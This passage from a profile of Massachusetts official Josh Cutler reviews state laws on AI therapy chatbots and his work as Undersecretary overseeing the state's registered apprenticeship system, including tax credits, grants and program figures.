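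Cutler's approach to the psychologist's chatbot looks somewhat better than the Illinois ban. Therapists are in short supply, and the law firm Manatt notes in *AI Use in Mental Health* that some studies have found that therapy chatbots improve users' symptoms. It seems reasonable to permit a supervised chatbot that a patient has agreed to use. But *CommonWealth Beacon* quoted researchers who warned that errors by GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, could be subtle and very convincing in medical settings. A psychologist who checks in once a week could easily miss them. The Illinois ban avoids that risk, but patients lose any benefit they might have gotten from a well-supervised chatbot.

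Nevada passed a similar law in 2025, which MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* groups with the Illinois law. Utah's 2025 law is closer to Cutler's thinking, since it lets mental health chatbots operate if they clearly disclose what they are. Unlike Cutler's bill, it regulates the chatbots themselves, so it also covers apps that have no clinicians.

At least six more states acted in 2026. Tennessee and Idaho barred AI systems from posing as qualified mental health professionals, as MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reported in April. Maine, Vermont, Rhode Island and Colorado then restricted AI therapy more directly, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) lists mental health among the areas where Republican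 and Democratic states increasingly pass similar AI laws.

Most of these laws rest on the state's power to license therapists, as Cutler's bill did. He used that power only to supervise people who already had licenses, whereas Illinois and the states that followed it also used it to bar unlicensed chatbots from providing therapy. The Vermont bill is closest to his approach. Its title nearly matches that of H.1974, and the Vermont Legislature's *Senate proposal of amendment* treats a licensee's misuse of AI as unprofessional conduct, which is subject to professional discipline. But the Vermont bill's stated purpose is to ensure that AI systems do not deliver care independently, which was not an aim of H.1974.

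Rhode Island legislators had once copied Cutler's text, but the state enacted a different law in June 2026. It requires informed consent before AI assists in therapy, as H.1974 would have done. It also reserves treatment decisions for licensed professionals and forbids companies to offer therapy without one, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). A companion law requires chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

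A later Massachusetts bill on the subject does not derive from Cutler's. It began as S.46, a proposal by Senators Michael Moore and James Eldridge on health insurers' use of AI. In the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence*, Moore described it as modeled on a California law. In October 2025 the committee on advanced information technology replaced it with S.2632, which added a section on therapy. In the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence* (2025), that section repeats the Illinois law almost word for word, including the $10,000 fine. The bill went to Senate Ways and Means in April 2026, according to Legilist's *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

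In July, Moore also offered the same material as an amendment to a large economic development bill. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Text of amendment (76)* (2026) softens the Illinois rules slightly, letting AI detect a patient's emotions if a professional reviews the result. It also adds psychiatrists, whom Cutler's bill had named first, to the list of licensed professionals. The Illinois list had left out physicians.

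The Senate passed the economic development bill on July 23, 2026, and State Senator Jo Comerford expected a conference committee to reconcile it with the House version. The Senate's announcement, in Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), highlights several AI amendments but does not mention Moore's. It also describes new safety rules for large AI developers, which the attorney general could enforce in court. Finegold, who had proposed a registry of such companies in S.31, was the senator in charge of the bill.

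## Running the state's apprenticeship system

In January 2024 the Healey administration named Cutler Undersecretary of Apprenticeship, Work-Based Learning, and Policy in the Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development. Cutler called the job a "great opportunity to advance the workforce issues I've championed" as House labor chair. The heads of the state AFL-CIO, the building trades unions and the Massachusetts Business Roundtable supported the choice.

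According to the announcement, which iBerkshires published, Cutler would be in charge of the Division of Apprentice Standards and the Department of Economic Research. He would also work with the state's education department on career pathways that combine work and learning, and handle policy on subjects such as the future of work and caregiving.

### An empty seat in the House

Cutler's resignation from the House took effect at noon on Sunday, February 4, 2024, according to his letter in the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *Journal of the House* (2024). The House's own record is a better source than Ballotpedia, which lists his departure as Friday, February 2, probably his last working day.

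House Speaker Ron Mariano decided not to hold a special election before the busiest part of the session, and the district had no representative for the rest of the year. In a February 15 statement, state Republican Party chair Amy Carnevale accused Mariano of putting politics first (MassGOP, 2024). The Franklin Observer's *State GOP Complains of Stonewalling in 6th Plymouth* also quotes her complaint that five towns would have no voice in the budget. Carnevale had an obvious partisan interest, but she was right that the towns had no vote in the House.

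Kenneth Sweezey, the Republican whom Cutler had beaten in 2022, won the seat that November. He defeated Rebecca Coletta, Cutler's friend and law partner, by 14,908 votes to 13,234. Coletta carried Duxbury by 369 votes, according to the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *2024 State Representative General Election*. Cutler had won the town by 2,212 two years earlier. Many Duxbury voters had probably backed him more because he was a local man and an incumbent than because he was a Democrat.

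### A broader title

Cutler still had his original title in June 2024, when his old college, Skidmore, published *Josh Cutler ’94 named Mass. Undersecretary of Apprenticeship* (2024). By April 8, 2025, he was Undersecretary of Labor, according to a state press release reproduced in Mass Insider's *Governor Healey Helps Employers by Giving Tax Cut for Apprentices Hired* (2025). Mike Doheny had held that title before Healey made him acting labor secretary in January 2023, as WBUR (2023) reported.

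Cutler's new title is broader than his old one, but it seems to have changed his public work only a little. Most of his statements since then have been about apprenticeship. The main exception is the wage data that employers file under the salary range law. He presented that data to business groups as Undersecretary of Labor. The department has a second undersecretary, Alysia Ordway, for workforce development. She oversees the office modernizing the state's workforce system, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development.

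Cutler still held the post on July 24, 2026, and there is no sign that he has left since.

### How a registered apprenticeship works

A registered apprenticeship is a paid job with formal training, and it usually lasts from one to four years, according to the National Immigration Forum (2026). It starts with a sponsor, which can be an employer, a group of employers, a union or another organization. A hospital that wants to train medical assistants, for example, writes a program that sets out what apprentices will learn on the job, how many hours they will work, what classes they will take and how their pay will rise.

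The Division of Apprentice Standards then checks the program against state standards and registers it. Amaya Grama of the division explained the main requirements to a state commission in March 2026. Many programs require at least 2,000 hours of supervised work, about a year at full time, and apprentices must earn at least $15 an hour. These details come from Citizen Portal's *State officials pitch apprenticeships and pre‑apprenticeships to expand disability employment* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the meeting, and may contain errors.

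Each apprentice signs an agreement with the sponsor, earns wages and raises during the training, and finishes with a nationally recognized credential. People who are not ready for this can take a pre-apprenticeship, a shorter course that may be unpaid and can lead to interviews with a registered program.

Employers can recover some of the cost through a state tax credit of up to $4,800 per apprentice. The occupation has to be on the state's list, and the division has to approve the credit. The credit is refundable, so an employer that owes $3,000 in state tax and has a $4,800 credit pays no tax and gets $1,800 back.

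For 2025, the division approved $988,800 in tax credits for 50 employers that hired 206 apprentices, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *More Massachusetts Employers Use Governor Healey’s Apprenticeship Tax Credit to Hire* (2026). That is $4,800 per apprentice. In 2024, the total was $480,000 for 100 apprentices.

| Industry | Apprentices, 2024 | Apprentices, 2025 |
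|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | 26 | 54 |
| Health care | 20 | 52 |
| Education, mostly child care | 36 | 45 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 18 | 38 |

The credit doubled in a year but is still small. Employers claimed it for only about one in fifty of the state's more than 10,000 active apprentices. As with the disability hiring credit that Cutler sponsored in the House, the claims do not show how many of these people employers would have hired anyway.

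### The apprenticeship bill he left behind

A year before he took charge of this system, Cutler tried to rewrite its rules with H.1857, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to apprenticeship standards* (2023). He filed the bill on January 10, 2023, and six other representatives signed it.

The bill's main idea was to let newer industries measure an apprentice's progress by skill as well as by time. It applied to "expansion industries", meaning those with few apprentices that the labor secretary considered critical to a region's economy. Apprentices there could have advanced by showing they had mastered the work, or through a mix of skills tests and hours.

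The drafting undercut this idea. One definition let the head of the apprenticeship agency set a separate minimum number of hours for expansion industries, but two later sections required at least 2,000 hours from every apprentice. A medical assistant who mastered the job in 1,200 hours would apparently still have had to work the remaining 800. Passing a skills test might have led to an earlier raise, but it would not have shortened the apprenticeship.

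Other sections required apprentices' pay to rise with skill and to average at least half of a fully qualified worker's rate over the apprenticeship. Most apprentices would have had at least 150 hours of classroom instruction a year, though licensed trades would have followed their own rules. The agency could also have imposed sanctions on a bad program in stages, without having to cancel it.

The bill failed, but the administration has since done several of the things it proposed.

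| Proposal in H.1857 | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turn the Division of Apprentice Standards into a department | Still a division |
| Set up a new apprenticeship council, with four seats each for labor and management | The administration has reestablished a council |
| Waive the apprentice's fee for veterans who receive federal education benefits | No registration fees for veterans |
| Open the tax credit to more industries chosen by the labor secretary | A 2023 tax law added clean energy and education |

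Cutler may have pushed for the council and the fee waiver from inside the department, but the department's announcements do not show whose ideas they were. The wider tax credit was part of a package that Healey signed while Cutler was still in the House.

Cutler bears some responsibility for the bill's failure. The committee he chaired held a hearing on the bill on July 18, 2023, but had not reported it out when he left six months later. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's bill history, the House extended the committee's deadline twice after his departure. The committee endorsed the bill on August 12, 2024, twelve days after formal sessions ended. The bill then went to House Ways and Means, where it died at the end of the year.

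### Grants and fees

The administration has relied mainly on grants to spread apprenticeship beyond construction. Four of the larger grant rounds are listed below. The figures come from State House News Service's *Apprenticeship Model Gaining Currency Across Sectors* (2024) and three labor department announcements: *The Healey-Driscoll Administration Announces $5 Million in Apprenticeship Expansion and Opportunity Grants* (2024), *Healey-Driscoll Administration Announces $2.1 Million to Expand Apprenticeship in Massachusetts* (2025) and *Healey-Driscoll Administration Announces $1.4 Million in Registered Apprenticeship Grants* (2026).

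| Announced | Amount | Organizations | Planned places |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $5 million | 25 | 1,000 |
| November 2024 | $3.2 million | 29 | 514 |
| November 2025 | $2.1 million | 34 | 330, including pre-apprentices |
| April 2026 | $1.4 million | 5 | 256, all in early childhood education |

The state awarded roughly $5,000 to $6,400 per place in these rounds. But the places were only planned at the time of the award, and some are not apprenticeships. According to the list of recipients, more than a third of the 330 places in November 2025 were for pre-apprentices. About half of the 34 organizations got money to design new programs, mostly without training anyone yet.

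Federal money pays for some of the state's apprenticeship programs. A $5 million award from the U.S. Department of Labor supports early childhood apprenticeships, according to BusinessWest's *State Announces $1.8 Million to Build Talent Pipeline for Early Childhood Educators*. In July 2026 the state won another $1.5 million for apprenticeships in emerging industries.

The fee changes are much smaller. In January 2026 the division cut the annual fee for program sponsors from $300 to $250. This saves the little over 500 active programs a total of about $25,000 a year, but a $50 discount is unlikely to persuade many employers to start a program. The end of renewal fees for veterans in July 2026 helps about 450 apprentices, who already paid nothing in their first year.

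### What the numbers show

The division registered nearly 13,000 apprentices and 339 new programs between January 2023 and July 2026, according to the labor department's *Massachusetts Awarded More Than $1 Million For Registered Apprenticeship* (2026). Cutler arrived about a year into that period.

It is harder to tell how far apprenticeship has spread beyond construction. The same announcement reports 2,609 new apprentices in "expanded industries", about 20 percent of the total. Earlier announcements said nearly a quarter of active apprentices were in expansion industries such as health care, education and manufacturing. The two figures may use different definitions, and without a matching figure for January 2023, neither shows whether the share has grown. Growth in tax credit claims from health care and clean energy is better evidence, though those claims covered only 106 apprentices in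 2025.

Healey wants 100,000 new apprentices by 2036. The labor department's *Massachusetts Selected for National Apprenticeship Initiative to Expand Workforce Opportunities* (2026) reports that this goal helped the state win $200,000 and a place in a ten-state program for apprentices aged 16 to 24. Massachusetts has been registering about 3,600 apprentices a year and would need about 10,000 to meet the goal. At $5,000 a place, 100,000 apprentices would cost $500 million, and the state has awarded $13.5 million in grants since January 2023, so employers would have to pay for most of the growth.

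The department's 2026 updates report how many people start apprenticeships but give no completion rate, which is a more serious gap. An apprentice who quits after three months counts the same as one who earns a credential. The updates also cite no independent evaluation, and most of the employers and union officials they quote run programs or benefit from the credit.

At an apprenticeship event in November 2024, Suffolk University president Marisa Kelly cited a study in which apprenticeship graduates earned nearly 50 percent more in the year after their program than in the year before it. That figure leaves out everyone who dropped out. Many apprentices also earn very little before they start. At CGI, a technology company with staff in Massachusetts, 41 percent of apprentices had been unemployed for at least 27 weeks, so almost any steady job would have raised their income.

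### AI jobs and the tax credit

In January 2026 the labor department added 27 occupations to the tax credit list. Most are in manufacturing, shipping and defense, but seven belong to a group that the department describes as having AI-related credentials. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *Healey-Driscoll Administration Lowers Apprenticeship Fees for Employers, Expands Registered Apprenticeship Tax Credit* (2026) lists them:

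- AI consultant
- AI security specialist
- AI data annotator
- Machine learning data curator
- Systems engineer (AI solutions specialist)
- Cloud support specialist
- Health information management business analyst

Annotators and curators prepare the data that developers use to train AI models. The last two jobs on the list are closer to ordinary IT and office work.

Labor Secretary Lauren Jones presented the whole extension as a way to attract employers and make the state more competitive. Cutler said the changes would "help make Massachusetts a more affordable place to build a skilled workforce." The department gave no reason specific to AI.

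It is too early to judge uptake in the new occupations, which qualify for the credit only from 2026. The latest figures, which count 206 apprentices, cover tax year 2025. The department has published its credit figures each April, so the first count that includes the new occupations should come in spring 2027.

Data annotation looks like a risky choice for a program that lasts a year or more, because AI models can increasingly label data themselves. The state loses little if the jobs never appear, though, because it pays the credit only when an employer hires someone. That makes the credit a better design than the blockchain training fund Cutler proposed in 2022, which would have committed money to a single technology in advance.

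In this job, Cutler's comments on technology have been about training in general. At the November 2024 event, he said apprenticeship could help employers move to "skills-based hiring", or judging applicants by what they can do instead of by their degrees. He gave IT and cybersecurity certificates as examples of credentials that workers can take to another job. He does not mention AI in his statements in the department's 2026 apprenticeship announcements.

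### Cutler, Jones and Healey

Cutler shares responsibility for this work with people above and below him. Healey set the goal of 100,000 apprentices and signed the tax law that widened the credit. Jones runs the department and announced the November 2025 grants and the veterans' fee waiver. *Healey-Driscoll Administration Highlights Significant Progress on State Workforce Agenda* (2026), the labor department's review of two years of workforce policy, quotes Jones and Ordway on the results, including apprenticeship, and does not mention Cutler.

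The division also has its own director, Lara Thomas. According to a state job posting on The Muse, the director manages the division's budget, grants and tax credit program under the undersecretary's supervision, so Cutler supervises the person who runs the system. He can take some credit for its growth since February 2024, but not for the $5 million in grants announced eight days after he left the House, because others must have largely arranged them.

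His personal interests show most clearly in the work on disability. At the March 2026 commission meeting, he and Grama argued that apprenticeships were an underused route into work for people with disabilities. Grama pointed to a program at Bridgewater State University that prepares neurodivergent students and people with disabilities for jobs such as operating computer-controlled machine tools. Commission members were interested but wanted evidence, so they asked staff to look into getting data on how many people with disabilities take part in apprenticeships and how they fare.
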